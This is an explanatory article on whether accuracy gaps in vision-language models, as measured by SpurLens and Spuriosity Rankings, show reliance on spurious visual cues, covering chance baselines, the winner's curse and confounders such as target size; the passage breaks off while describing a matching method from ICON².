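# Does a Positive Accuracy Gap Prove That a Visual Cue Is Spurious?

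## What does the accuracy gap measure, and what is inferred from it?

Image models tend to recognise an object more reliably when its usual surroundings are in the picture. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues report that Llama-3.2, Meta's open model for images and text, recognises a fire hydrant in 96% of street scenes and in 83% of photographs where the hydrant is somewhere unusual, such as a warehouse. Researchers often conclude from such a gap that the model relies on the street when it should rely on the hydrant. They call the street a "spurious" cue, which roughly means something that correlates with the object but that the model should ignore.

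The suspicion is reasonable because a model learns to use whatever helps it predict the label during training, and surroundings often help. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2023) uses otters as an example. If most otter photographs contain water, a classifier may associate water with otters and then do worse on otters on land. The paper also mentions medical systems that learn from one hospital's data and may fail at another.

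We need a few terms to discuss whether a difference in accuracy proves that this has happened. The *target* is the object the model has to find, here the hydrant. A *cue* is another object or a piece of background that often appears with the target, such as the street. A model *relies* on a cue if changing only the cue changes its answer. An *intervention* tests this directly by changing one thing, such as erasing the street from a photograph, and holding everything else fixed. A *confounder* is a third factor that is correlated with the cue and also affects accuracy. For example, hydrants on streets might take up more of the frame than hydrants in warehouse corners, and big objects are easier to see. Accuracy would then differ between the two sets of photographs even if the model did not rely on the street.

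### Four kinds of picture

For any one target and any one cue, pictures fall into four groups.

| | Cue present | Cue absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Target present** | Hydrant on a street: "yes" is correct | Hydrant in a warehouse: "yes" is correct |
| **Target absent** | Street without a hydrant: "yes" is a hallucination | Neither one: "yes" is a hallucination |

*Perception accuracy* (PA) is the share of "yes" answers among pictures in the top row. The *hallucination rate* (HR) is the share of "yes" answers in the bottom row. Splitting each by the cue gives two gaps:

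- accuracy gap = P("yes" | target present, cue present) − P("yes" | target present, cue absent)
- hallucination gap = P("yes" | target absent, cue present) − P("yes" | target absent, cue absent)

For the hydrant the accuracy gap is 96 − 83 = 13 percentage points. A model that said "yes" to every picture would have perfect perception accuracy and no accuracy gap at all, so the accuracy figures mean little without the hallucination rate next to them. (SpurLens finds that hallucinations, too, are more common when the cue is there.)

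The gap is easy to confuse with the number of errors that missing cues cause overall. Let α be the share of target pictures that lack the cue. Overall accuracy is then a weighted average:

PA = α × PA(without cue) + (1 − α) × PA(with cue)

Rearranging gives:

PA(with cue) − PA = α × accuracy gap

Suppose one hydrant picture in ten has no street in it. Llama-3.2 would then be right 94.7% of the time overall, only 1.3 points below its score on street scenes, although the gap is 13 points. The 1.3-point difference is the gap multiplied by α, the share of target pictures without the cue. The SpurLens paper derives this relation because an earlier definition of bias compared accuracy on pictures with the cue to accuracy on all pictures of the target. When a cue nearly always accompanies its target, α is close to zero, so the gap can be many times larger than the earlier measure, and a large gap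 may concern very few pictures.

### How SpurLens picks a cue

SpurLens automates the search. It starts with a model to examine and a large collection of photographs that all contain the target, and it doesn't need the cues to be labeled in advance.

Hosseini and colleagues generate the candidates by prompting OpenAI's GPT-4 to list things that commonly appear with the target. One prompt is for objects and another is for background elements, and both specify that each item must be physical, visible and not part of the target. Each target gets 32 proposals, which for the howler monkey include tree branches, rain, bananas and bamboo. At this stage, the list reflects only GPT-4's associations with the target, and the photographs have not been used. The choice of language model seems to matter moderately. When the team tried Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5 72B instead, between 42% and 52% of the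 new proposals were near-equivalents of something GPT-4 had listed.

The pipeline then filters the candidates, again mostly by questioning GPT-4. It asks whether the candidate can exist without the target, whether it is part of the target, and whether almost all examples of one come with the other. Further prompts discard synonyms, look-alikes, obscure words and things without clear edges, such as sunlight. The team also reviewed detection results by hand. Some unsuitable candidates still get through. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, the strongest "cue" for a carrot is "vegetable" for all five models, with gaps between 24.9 and 33.6 points. For one model, the strongest cue for a motorcycle is a mirror. A carrot is a vegetable, and the mirror is normally attached to the motorcycle, so neither meets the pipeline's own definition of a cue.

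OWLv2, an object detector that can look for anything that has a name, then searches the photographs for each remaining cue. A photograph's score for a cue is the highest confidence OWLv2 assigns to any box it labels with that cue. SpurLens sorts the photographs by this score and compares the top K with the bottom K. K is 50 for photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images used to train many vision models, and 100 for COCO. One of the ImageNet collections has roughly 1,000 photographs per class, so the gap there compares the top 5% with the bottom 5%. As expected, the average gap shrinks as K grows and takes in less extreme photographs, though the team report that it levels off at around K = 60.

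OWLv2 does this well. Human annotators checked the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked photographs for 20 COCO classes, and they agreed with the detector on 89% of the top group and 96% of the bottom group. The team also recomputed the gap from human labels for 20 pairs of target and cue, and the results correlated with the automatic ones at r = 0.988. This is good evidence that the cue is present in one set of photographs and missing from the other, but it doesn't explain why the model does worse on the second set.

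The model under test is then asked the same yes-or-no question about each selected photograph in three wordings: whether it sees the target, whether the target is there, and an instruction to determine whether the target is there. Fifty photographs therefore give 150 answers, and changing one answer moves the accuracy by two-thirds of a percentage point. Most of the published gaps at K = 50 are multiples of this amount.

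SpurLens repeats the procedure for every remaining candidate and keeps the cue with the largest gap. On COCO, the cue it keeps for the fire hydrant is a storm drain for all five models, with a gap of 12.7 points for Llama-3.2 and 21.3 for GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. Picking the largest of many gaps inflates the result even if no cue matters, so the team computed a baseline from random rankings.

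### How large the gaps are

The team ran the pipeline on three collections. HardImageNet has 15 object classes that tend to appear with strong cues, and a second ImageNet selection has 100 classes. From COCO, the team used 79 of the 80 categories, leaving out "person" because it was too generic and would take too many resources to process. The table gives perception accuracy with and without the cue, in per cent, and the gap between them, in percentage points, all averaged over classes.

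| Model | COCO | ImageNet, 100 classes | HardImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3 / 80.1 / 15.2 | 98.4 / 91.7 / 6.7 | 99.3 / 93.4 / 5.9 |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9 / 86.4 / 10.5 | 97.0 / 83.3 / 13.8 | 98.0 / 88.2 / 9.7 |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0 / 80.0 / 14.8 | 90.6 / 72.9 / 17.7 | 93.1 / 78.1 / 15.0 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6 / 79.6 / 16.0 | 93.0 / 77.3 / 15.7 | 96.0 / 82.8 / 13.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 / 67.6 / 20.4 | 95.7 / 83.8 / 11.9 | 95.0 / 82.4 / 12.6 |

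Every gap in the table is positive, and some are big. On COCO, GPT-4o-mini misses about one target in eight when the cue is present and about one in three when it is absent.

Individual gaps vary widely around the averages. For GPT-4o-mini on COCO, the gap is 67.2 points for a keyboard with a wrist rest, 52.4 for a truck with a hitch and 42.0 for a car with a road, but only 1.3 for a giraffe with savannah. In the 100-class ImageNet selection, even the largest gap for the hard disk drive is negative. GPT-4o-mini does 2.7 points worse with that cue than without it. The gap therefore depends heavily on the kind of object and on which photographs of it the collection holds, and does not come from a uniform weakness of the model.

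Most of these models are old. LLaVA-v1.6, Qwen2-VL and Llama-3.2 are open models from 2024, and the published examples of GPT-4o-mini's failures date from March 2025. The 2026 revision added Qwen3.5, released that February. Its gap is smaller than that of its predecessor, Qwen2-VL, on COCO but larger on both ImageNet collections, which suggests that the problem is not simply fading as models improve. The class-by-class results for HardImageNet also cover a model from OpenAI's GPT-5 series, whose gaps include 22.7 points for a gymnastic horizontal bar with a foam pit, 13.3 for a dog sled with snow and 2.0 for a seat belt with a headrest. The tables contain no results for flagship models released since.

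The reported results also changed between versions for the same models. Hosseini and colleagues first reported a gap of 7.2 points for LLaVA-v1.6 on HardImageNet, with K = 50, then revised it to 13.2 with the same model, collection and K. For Llama-3.2 on COCO, accuracy with the cue rose from 84.6% to 95.0% while the gap barely changed, although K also increased from 50 to 100. The gap evidently depends on the whole procedure, including the candidate list and the prompts, as well as on the model.

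### Where the measure comes from

The comparison of top-ranked and bottom-ranked photographs predates SpurLens. Wang and colleagues introduced it as the "spurious gap" for ordinary image classifiers that choose one of ImageNet's thousand labels.

Their ranking instead used a single interpretable network. They examined the internal units that contributed most to each class. Annotators viewed the images that activated a unit most strongly, with heatmaps showing where the unit responded, and judged whether it was tracking the object itself or something else. Flowers, for example, were "core" for the daisy and "spurious" for the monarch butterfly. The annotators marked 630 of the 5,000 class-unit pairs as spurious, spread over 357 classes. An image's "spuriosity" was the average activation of its class's spurious units, after standardising each unit by its mean and standard deviation within the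 class. The spurious gap was the accuracy on the ten highest-ranked validation images minus the accuracy on the ten lowest.

Wang and colleagues computed this gap for 89 models, all of which did worse on the low-ranked images, by 10 to 30%. The gaps for individual classes were also similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.69. Wang and colleagues inferred that models learn the same biases from the same data. That may well be right, but the models were also all tested on the same twenty photographs per class. If the ten low-ranked photographs were harder to classify for some other reason, the gaps would be similar across models too.

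In 15.7% of the classes the gap was negative. In the most striking case, images of car wheels, accuracy was 54.2% lower when the cue, the body of the car, was prominent. Their explanation is that the car body is also a cue for a different label, "car", which the model then tends to predict instead. This is plausible, but it means that positive and strongly negative gaps both count as signs of reliance on spurious cues, and only a gap near zero would be evidence against it.

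SpurLens calculates the accuracy gap in the same way as *Spuriosity Rankings* but uses it for a different purpose. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, people first decided whether a cue was spurious, and the gap then measured how much a spurious cue hurt the model's accuracy. SpurLens uses GPT-4 to propose and filter candidate cues, then relies on the gap instead of human judgment to identify which ones are spurious. This requires a stronger inference than measuring the effect of a cue that people have already judged spurious.

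### From a gap to a spurious cue

The SpurLens paper states that a large positive gap "indicates that f_i is truly spurious for t", where f_i is a candidate cue and t is the target. Stating the rule openly makes it possible to test.

Elsewhere, Hosseini and colleagues use causal language. They summarize the recognition results as "removing these cues reduces accuracy", and they show photographs that GPT-4o gets wrong "because the image lacks a spurious feature". But their main comparison didn't remove cues from images. The hydrant in the warehouse is a different hydrant, photographed with different lighting, distance and clutter. They did edit pictures in a separate experiment on hallucination, but there they deleted the target, not the cue. Wang and colleagues had already blurred this distinction by calling their lowest-ranked images "natural counterfactuals". Strictly speaking, a counterfactual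 picture is a copy that differs from the original only in the cue. Yang, Lee and colleagues came closer to that when they built a benchmark from questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, because they used synthetic counterfactual pictures to decide which errors came from spurious correlations.

In one of the GPT-4o failures, the target is a motorcycle and the missing cue is a glove. Asked whether the person is riding a motorcycle, GPT-4o answers that the vehicle is a scooter. This seems more likely to be because the vehicle looks like a scooter than because the glove is missing. People on scooters may often ride with bare hands, in which case the type of vehicle would explain both the absent glove and the "wrong" answer.

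A confounder of this sort can produce the whole gap. Suppose a model ignores the street completely and recognises 98% of large hydrants and 78% of small ones. Suppose also that 90% of the hydrants in street scenes are large, but only 25% of those elsewhere. The model's accuracy is then 0.90 × 98 + 0.10 × 78 = 96% in street scenes and 0.25 × 98 + 0.75 × 78 = 83% in the other photographs, which matches Llama-3.2's figures to the nearest percentage point. The proportions are invented and are not evidence about the real photographs, but the example shows that accuracies of 96% and 83% alone cannot distinguish a model that relies on the street from one that struggles with small hydrants.

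So the route from a positive gap to the word "spurious" has three steps, and each needs its own evidence.

1. **The gap is not chance.** It has to be larger than the differences that turn up when one sorts the same photographs at random, tries as many rankings and keeps the best one.
2. **The cue produces it.** If someone took the storm drain out of the street scene and left the hydrant as it was, the model would have to miss the hydrant more often. Size, blur, occlusion and doubtful labels are all rival explanations, and a bigger sample does nothing to exclude them, because a confounder is just as present in ten thousand photographs as in fifty.
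3. **Relying on the cue is an error.** Even a model that demonstrably uses the storm drain might be using it well. Hydrants do stand near storm drains, and a person squinting at a small red blur beside the kerb would take the kerb into account. To call the cue spurious one has to say what the model should have done with it, and an accuracy figure does not contain that information.

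## How much of a gap would chance produce?

Suppose someone shuffles the photographs of fire hydrants and subtracts a model's accuracy on the last 100 from its accuracy on the first 100. The difference will be small, and it is as likely to be negative as positive. If they shuffle 16 times and keep only the largest difference, it will be negative only if all 16 are, which has about a 1 in 65,000 chance. SpurLens keeps the largest gap from a list of candidate cues, so it would find a positive gap for almost every class even if no cue affected any answer.

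Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *MUSE* (2025), a paper on experiments that compare several treatments, explains that extreme results are more likely to be selected, even when only sampling noise made them extreme. In a workshop poster, Hosseini and colleagues concluded that SpurLens finds "spurious features in nearly all image classes". But noise would also produce positive gaps in nearly all classes, so the size of the gaps matters much more than how many are positive.

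### The random baseline

Hosseini and colleagues, the SpurLens team, measured this effect. For each class and model, they ranked the photographs at random 16 times, computed the 16 gaps and kept the largest. They repeated this 16 times and averaged the 16 largest gaps. The table shows the reported gap followed by this random baseline, in percentage points, averaged over classes. There is no baseline for Qwen3.5.

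| Model | HardImageNet (reported / random) | COCO (reported / random) | ImageNet, 100 classes (reported / random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 5.9 / 5.3 | 15.2 / 8.7 | 6.7 / 5.0 |
| Llama-3.2 | 15.0 / 8.5 | 14.8 / 8.6 | 17.7 / 9.4 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 13.2 / 7.4 | 16.0 / 8.4 | 15.7 / 8.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.6 / 9.1 | 20.4 / 10.6 | 11.9 / 8.3 |

Random rankings reach more than half of the reported gap in all twelve comparisons. For Qwen2-VL on HardImageNet, they reach 90% of it.

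### Why the baseline is so large

The baseline is large mainly because 50 or 100 photographs is a small sample. If a model finds the target in a share p of the photographs, the standard error of the difference between two random groups of K photographs is

SE = √(2p(1 − p) / K)

For Qwen2-VL on COCO, K is 100 and p is about 0.877, halfway between its accuracies with and without the cue. The standard error is then 4.64 points.

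The other ingredient is how far the best of n random draws tends to lie above the average. For draws from a standard normal distribution, with density φ and cumulative distribution Φ, the expected maximum is

E(max) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

This is a special case of the formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). For n = 16, it gives about 1.77. Chen and Tyler (1999) found a close approximation that needs no integration, Φ⁻¹(0.5264^(1/n)), which gives 1.76. Multiplying 4.64 by 1.77 gives an expected largest gap of 8.2 points, close to the 8.7 the team measured. The same calculation gives 8.3 for Llama-3.2 (measured 8.6), 8.2 for LLaVA-v1.6 (measured 8.4) and 10.4 for GPT-4o-mini (measured 10.6).

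The calculation is rough. It assumes that the gaps are normally distributed and that a model gives the same answer to all three wordings of the question. If the answers sometimes differ, averaging them reduces the noise. The calculation also uses one accuracy for all classes, which overstates the noise because classes with accuracy near 100% have very little. Finally, it uses the midpoint of the two reported accuracies to approximate accuracy on randomly chosen photographs. On HardImageNet, where K is 50, the formula gives 6.6 points for Qwen2-VL and 12.4 for Llama-3.2, well above the measured 5.3 and 8.5. The close match on COCO may therefore be partly due to errors that cancel out.

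### What the excess over the baseline shows

Chance can't explain the average gap on COCO. The largest of 16 random gaps varies by about 2.5 points from class to class, so an average over 79 classes would vary by only about 0.3 points. Qwen2-VL's average is 6.5 points above the baseline. On HardImageNet, its average is only 0.6 points above the baseline. An average over the 15 classes there would vary by about 0.4 points by chance, so chance could explain this result.

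The baseline also depends on the choice of 16 rankings. If all 32 of GPT-4's candidates for a class survived the filters, the multiplier would be about 2.06 instead of 1.77, and Qwen2-VL's baseline on HardImageNet would rise to about 6.2, above the reported gap. But cues such as "tree" and "branch" will rank many of the same photographs highly, so they count as fewer than two independent attempts, which lowers the baseline. A better baseline would keep the actual cue rankings and shuffle the model's answers among the photographs, which would preserve the number of candidates and their overlap.

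The evidence against chance is better for HardImageNet. The collection comes with its own ranking from 2022, which nobody chose by testing these models. It gives a gap of 5.8 points for Qwen2-VL and 7.5 for LLaVA-v1.6. Because this is a single ranking fixed in advance, it doesn't suffer from the winner's curse, and its gaps should be compared with zero rather than with the random baseline that Hosseini and colleagues list beside them (7.4 for LLaVA). For Qwen2-VL, the standard error of the 15-class average is about 0.8 points, so 5.8 is about seven standard errors above zero. The difference in selection also weakens the paper's claim that SpurLens is "more effective than past work", since SpurLens could pick the best of many rankings and the older method had only one.

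Subtracting the baseline from the reported gap doesn't always recover the true effect. Suppose 16 cues have gaps with independent standard errors of 4.64 points. If every cue really raises accuracy by 7 points, the largest observed gap will average 7 + 8.2 = 15.2 points. If one cue raises accuracy by 15 points and the others do nothing, that cue will usually have the largest gap, so picking the largest adds little, and the average is again about 15.2. Subtracting the 8.2-point baseline leaves about 7 points in both cases, which is correct in the first case but less than half the true effect in the second.

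An average above the baseline is also weak evidence about any particular cue. Qwen2-VL's winning cues on HardImageNet include goggles for the dog sled, a helmet for the ski and a water bottle for sunglasses, each with a gap of 2.0 points. A gap of that size is a difference of three answers, which could all come from one photograph. Five of the 15 classes have this same gap. In the 100-class ImageNet selection, Qwen2-VL's winning cues for the leopard (a fence) and the bee (grass) have gaps of zero, and its winning cue for the hard disk drive (a desk) has a gap of −1.3.

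The fire hydrant is a less clear case. Llama-3.2's gap for the storm drain is 12.7 points on COCO. If its accuracy on hydrants is about 90%, the largest of 16 random gaps would be at least that big about 2% of the time. This would be fairly convincing evidence against chance if the hydrant were the only class, but with 79 classes, we would expect one or two to have an equally unlikely gap by chance.

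Some cues have gaps too large for chance to explain. With 79 classes and up to 32 candidates each, there are up to 2,528 comparisons, so a gap has to exceed about 4.1 standard errors to keep the chance of any false positive below 5%. At K = 100, the standard error is at most 7.1 points, when accuracy is 50%, so a gap above roughly 29 points passes for any class. At least seven of Qwen2-VL's COCO cues have gaps above 29 points, including a hitch for the truck (43.3), a wrist rest for the keyboard (42.2) and a DVD player for the television (39.7). Another of the seven is "vegetable" for the carrot, so a cue can pass this test without being sensible.

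### What the other checks test

Hosseini and colleagues report several more checks, mostly of whether the cue is in the picture. Human annotators agreed with the detector about as often on ImageNet (90%) as on COCO (93%), but they looked at only ten photographs from each end of a ranking. The gap is calculated from 50 or 100, and some of the additional photographs are probably less clear. Still, detection errors are unlikely to have created the gaps. Errors unrelated to how hard the target is to see mix the two groups and make the gap smaller. At the COCO error rates, such errors would reduce the measured gap to about 85% of the real one.

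The correlation between the original gaps and those recomputed from human labels could be as high as the reported 0.988 even if chance had produced every gap. The annotators relabelled the same photographs, and the model's answers to them stayed the same. If the bottom 100 happened to include several difficult photographs, these would lower accuracy under both sets of labels.

The team also tried two other object detectors. GroundingDINO produced many false positives and YOLO World missed many objects, but their scores generally correlated with OWLv2's. The strength of the correlation varied by cue. The correlation again supports the labels, but it is not evidence about how the cue affects the model's answers.

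The test of different values of K is more relevant to chance. Selection noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so doubling K from 50 to 100 would reduce a gap caused entirely by noise by about 29%. It is therefore mildly reassuring that the gap levels off at around K = 60. However, the 60 highest-ranked photographs include the 50 highest-ranked ones, so nearby values of K would give similar gaps in any case.

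### Choosing on one half and measuring on the other

The standard remedy is to choose the cue on one set of photographs and measure its gap on another. For each class, the researcher splits the photographs at random into two halves, finds the cue with the largest gap in one half, and computes that cue's gap in the other. The luck that enlarged the cue's gap in the first half doesn't carry over to the second, so a cue with no effect will have an average gap of zero there. The researcher can therefore compare the measured gap with zero instead of 8.7 points.

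*Valuing Winners* (2026), which compares corrections for randomized experiments, notes that splitting the data eliminates the winner's curse but widens the confidence interval, and that the researcher may pick the wrong winner from the smaller sample. Cross-fitting, in which the halves swap roles and the researcher averages the two estimates, recovers some of the lost precision.

Splitting the photographs in half would have moderate drawbacks for SpurLens. A class with 1,000 photographs would have 500 in each half, so K = 50 would compare the top and bottom 10% instead of 5%. Some COCO classes may have too few photographs with the cue to keep K at 100, and lowering K to 50 would raise the standard error from about 4.6 to 6.6 points. Cross-fitting would make up for much of this if SpurLens selected the same cue in both halves. If it selected snow for the dog sled in one half and goggles in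 the other, the average would describe the selection procedure rather than either cue, and the researcher should report the disagreement.

Some of the noise can be avoided without splitting. For many cues, most photographs have a detector score of zero, and Hosseini and colleagues shuffle these before ranking, so the bottom K is a random sample from a much larger set of photographs without the cue. Testing the model on more of that set could lower the standard error at K = 100 from about 4.6 points to roughly 3.3.

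Splitting leaves one test per class, but the 79 tests still need a correction for multiple comparisons. At Qwen2-VL's average accuracy, a cue would need a gap of about 21 points in the second half to be significant with K = 50. Testing all 2,528 candidates on the full collection with K = 100 would require about 19 points. Splitting therefore doesn't make a real cue easier to detect, but it does give an unbiased estimate of the gap's size. *MUSE* also mentions shrinkage and empirical Bayes methods, which partly correct the bias by using the spread of all the estimates to pull extreme ones towards the average. These methods would also need the gaps of the candidates that weren't selected, and the SpurLens tables list only the selected ones.

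None of these methods removes a confounder such as target size, because it would be present in both halves.

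## Are the pictures without the cue harder to read?

A dog's collar is thin, so it shows up clearly only in photographs taken fairly close to the dog. If someone sorts dog photographs by whether a collar is visible, the distant and blurry ones will mostly end up in the group without visible collars. A model will then do worse on that group even if it has learned nothing about collars.

How clearly the dog is visible is a confounder here. Target size is the most obvious one, but there are others. With occlusion, a sofa that hides most of a dog may also hide its collar. Blur or darkness can hide a storm drain and make the hydrant next to it harder to recognise. A truck's hitch is visible from behind but not from the front, so pictures with and without a visible hitch may show trucks from different viewpoints. If the edge of the frame cuts off the lower half of a bus, it also cuts off the curb.

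### A gap from size alone

Suppose a model ignores the cue completely and finds 98% of large targets and 70% of small ones. Suppose also that 90% of the pictures with the cue show large targets, but only 36% of the pictures without it do. The model's accuracy is then:

- with the cue: 0.90 × 98 + 0.10 × 70 = 95.2%
- without the cue: 0.36 × 98 + 0.64 × 70 = 80.1%

The gap is 15.1 points, close to the 15.2-point gap between Qwen2-VL's average accuracies on COCO (95.3% and 80.1%). The proportions are invented to match, as in the earlier hydrant example.

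When size is the only thing that matters, the gap is a product of two differences:

gap = (share of large targets with the cue − share without it) × (accuracy on large targets − accuracy on small ones)

In the example this is 0.54 × 28. The first difference is at most 1, so size can't produce a gap bigger than the difference in accuracy between large and small targets. GPT-4o-mini's gap for keyboards with and without a wrist rest is 67.2 points, so size could account for all of it only if the model missed at least two thirds of the small keyboards.

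Target size wouldn't have to explain all of the average gap, because picking the best of many cues also inflates it. If luck accounted for 8 of Qwen2-VL's 15 points, size would only have to account for the other 7, and a difference of 25 percentage points in the share of large targets would be enough for that.

### Collars, lapel pins and wrist rests

Several of the largest gaps that Hosseini and colleagues found on COCO involve small accessories. The table shows some of these gaps in percentage points, along with two pairs for comparison. A dash means a different cue had the largest gap for that model.

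| Target and cue | Qwen2-VL | Qwen3.5 | Llama-3.2 | LLaVA-v1.6 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, collar | 21.8 | 25.4 | 30.2 | 14.3 | 28.1 |
| Tie, lapel pin | 33.3 | 28.5 | – | 17.7 | – |
| Truck, hitch | 43.3 | – | – | 33.9 | 52.4 |
| Keyboard, wrist rest | 42.2 | 28.5 | 19.1 | 45.7 | 67.2 |
| Cat, collar | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | – | 5.7 |
| Car, road | 26.0 | 15.7 | 17.0 | – | 42.0 |

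A model probably doesn't need a lapel pin to recognise a tie. SpurLens ranks photographs by how confidently the OWLv2 detector finds the pin, and the detector can only find pins that are large and clear enough in the photograph. A lapel pin is about a centimetre across, and a tie is about eight centimetres wide. If the detector needs ten pixels to find the pin, the tie in the same photograph will be about 80 pixels wide. The top of the ranking would then consist of close, sharp photographs of ties, while the bottom would include ties at any distance. Some people in the bottom group may be wearing pins too far away to see. The human annotators who checked the detector couldn't have corrected this, since they couldn't see those pins either.

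This is only a hypothesis. The SpurLens tables don't give the size of the targets, and the method compares the two groups of photographs without matching them on size or clarity.

Cats wear the same kind of collar as dogs but have a much smaller accuracy gap. One possible reason is that people usually photograph cats up close, so a cat is easy to recognise even without a visible collar. Dogs are more likely to be in the background of a street or park. But the gap would also be smaller for cats if models associated collars more strongly with dogs than with cats.

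Cars and roads fit the hypothesis less well. A road is large, so a detector can find it even when the cars on it are tiny. Photographs with a lot of road might, if anything, show smaller cars, which would make the gap negative. Instead, the gap is between 15.7 and 42.0 points for the four models where the road was the strongest cue. This looks more like reliance on the road, but other confounders are still possible. A COCO photograph with a car but no road may mainly show something else, such as a crowd or a shop window, with part of a car at the edge. Occlusion or cropping would then make the car hard to find.

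### Do models miss small targets?

Size can explain much of the gap only if models miss small targets far more often than large ones. The benchmark in *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) has multiple-choice questions about which object is in a picture, grouped by how much of the picture the object covers. GPT-4o-mini answered 68.7% correctly when the object covered less than 30% of the picture, 85.1% when it covered 30 to 60%, and 87.9% when it covered more. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 73.6% to 90.7% between the first two groups, then fell to 86.3% for the largest objects.

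Even if every COCO picture with the cue came from the group with the largest objects and every picture without it came from the group with the smallest, these accuracies would give GPT-4o-mini a gap of only 19.2 points, less than its actual COCO average of 20.4. However, the group with the smallest objects includes both objects that cover 1% of the picture and objects that cover 29%, and the model probably does much worse on the smaller ones. The questions are also multiple choice, so some correct answers are lucky guesses. And the groups contain different kinds of objects, which may differ in difficulty for reasons other than size.

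An experiment that changes the size of the same target avoids this last problem. In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) sorted questions about text in photographs, such as the words on a sign, by whether the answer covered less than 0.5%, 0.5 to 5%, or more than 5% of the picture. They then cropped a square around the answer, enlarged it, and gave it to the model together with the original picture. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 65.8% to 75.6% on the smallest answers, but only from 69.2% to 71.7% on the largest. For LLaVA-1.5, an older relative of the LLaVA model in SpurLens, accuracy on the smallest answers rose from 39.4% to 70.0%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that small size causes the errors.

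Besides changing the size, though, the crop removes the surroundings and shows the model where to look. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) mentions a 2026 paper in which Liu and colleagues argue that zooming in helps mainly because it removes the background. If they are right, cropping experiments overstate the effect of size. Reading small print may also depend on size more than recognising a truck does.

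Shi and colleagues have a cleaner experiment. These models divide a picture into patches and turn each one into a token, a unit of input that the model processes. A target's effective size is the number of tokens it spans:

S = m × s / t

where m is the target's width in the original picture in pixels (for targets that aren't square, the square root of width times height), s is the factor by which the picture is enlarged or shrunk before the model receives it, and t is the width of a token in pixels. Google's Gemini 3.8 lets users change the number of tokens without changing the picture, so the background and the position of the target stay the same. With targets 8 pixels wide, the model found 44% at the lowest setting, 54% at the middle one and 71% at the highest.

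Newer models have this problem too. Shi and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-6.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4. Newer models need fewer tokens per target, but all the models have a limited number of tokens per picture. Models found half the targets at values of S ranging from below 0.3 to 1.28. Qwen2-VL's tokens cover 28 by 28 pixels, so if it falls in the same range, it would miss half of all targets at some width between about 8 and 36 pixels. However, the task was harder than SpurLens's. The models had to mark the position of every copy of a target, mostly in drawings and artificial images, rather than say whether a photograph contains a dog.

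*Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) varied the quality, size and location of objects and the number of distractors in controlled experiments. Lower quality, smaller size, distractors and some locations each independently reduced accuracy. Matching photographs on size alone would therefore leave other differences in difficulty.

### Small targets can also increase reliance

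Size could also have the opposite effect, by making a model depend more on the background. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) tested this with ordinary image classifiers in *Corner Cases*. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled the holes with generated background, and pasted the objects back in at widths of 56, 84 or 112 pixels in a 224-pixel-wide picture. They placed the objects in the centre or the top right corner, on either their own background or one from a random other picture.

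The table shows the percentage accuracy of two of the classifiers for objects in the centre. The differences are in percentage points and come from the unrounded figures.

| Classifier and object width | Own background | Random background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base, 56 pixels | 59.6 | 20.2 | 39.5 |
| ConvNeXt-Base, 84 pixels | 74.4 | 50.8 | 23.6 |
| ConvNeXt-Base, 112 pixels | 79.8 | 67.4 | 12.4 |
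| ResNet-50, 56 pixels | 45.8 | 11.8 | 34.0 |
| ResNet-50, 84 pixels | 62.2 | 23.4 | 38.8 |
| ResNet-50, 112 pixels | 72.4 | 55.9 | 16.6 |

The column for objects on their own background supports the confounding explanation. Only the object's size changes there, yet accuracy still differs by 20 points for ConvNeXt-Base and 27 for ResNet-50, close to the 28 points in the worked example. Position matters less, since moving the object to the corner of its own background lowers ConvNeXt-Base's accuracy by 3 to 9 points.

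The last column supports the reliance explanation. Changing the background has a large effect on accuracy, and for ConvNeXt-Base the effect is three times as large for the smallest objects as for the largest. For ResNet-50 the effect peaks at the middle size, but it is still about twice as large for the smallest objects as for the largest. This makes sense, because a very small object provides little information, so the classifier has little to use besides the background.

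However, a random background removes a helpful cue and often suggests a different label, and these classifiers have to choose one label out of a thousand. In SpurLens, the model only has to detect whether the target is there, so a misleading background may cause fewer errors. The pasted rectangles also look unnatural. Fatima and colleagues looked for the same pattern across ImageNet classes by removing the object and measuring how often ConvNeXt-Base still gave the right label. It did so more often in classes with small, off-centre objects, but the correlation was weak.

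If the model's reliance on the cue depends on target size, it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from reliance and how much from size. Suppose a model finds 98% of large targets whether or not the cue is there, but 80% of small targets with the cue and 60% without it. If the size mix is the same as before, with 90% large targets in pictures with the cue and 36% in pictures without it, the gap is 22.5 points. We could try to remove the effect of size by giving both groups the same mix, but the gap would be 2.0 points if both had 90% large targets and 12.8 points if both had 36%. Neither number is more correct, and it is more informative to give the gap separately for each size. Here it is zero for large targets and 20 points for small ones.

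### Comparing like with like

*ICON²* (Sudhakar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for this kind of problem in research on self-driving cars. The paper compares how well an object detector worked in richer and poorer parts of New York, using average precision (AP), a score that rewards a detector for finding objects and penalises false detections. For cars, AP rose with income, from 48.7 in low-income areas to 49.6 in middle-income areas and 53.2 in high-income areas. For pedestrians, it fell as income rose, from 38.6 to 37.3 to 29.7.

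They considered five possible confounders: object size, occlusion, time of day, weather and type of scene. For each one, they calculated the score that an area would have if nothing else mattered:

ProxyAP(a) = Σ P(e | a) × AP(e)

Here a is the income group, e is a value of the confounder, such as "small", and P(e | a) is the share of objects in that group with this value. The worked example above uses the same calculation, with the cue in place of income. A confounder ranks highly if these predicted scores differ a lot between income groups. The final step is to compare the groups again using only objects with the same value of the confounder, for example by comparing small cars only with small cars.

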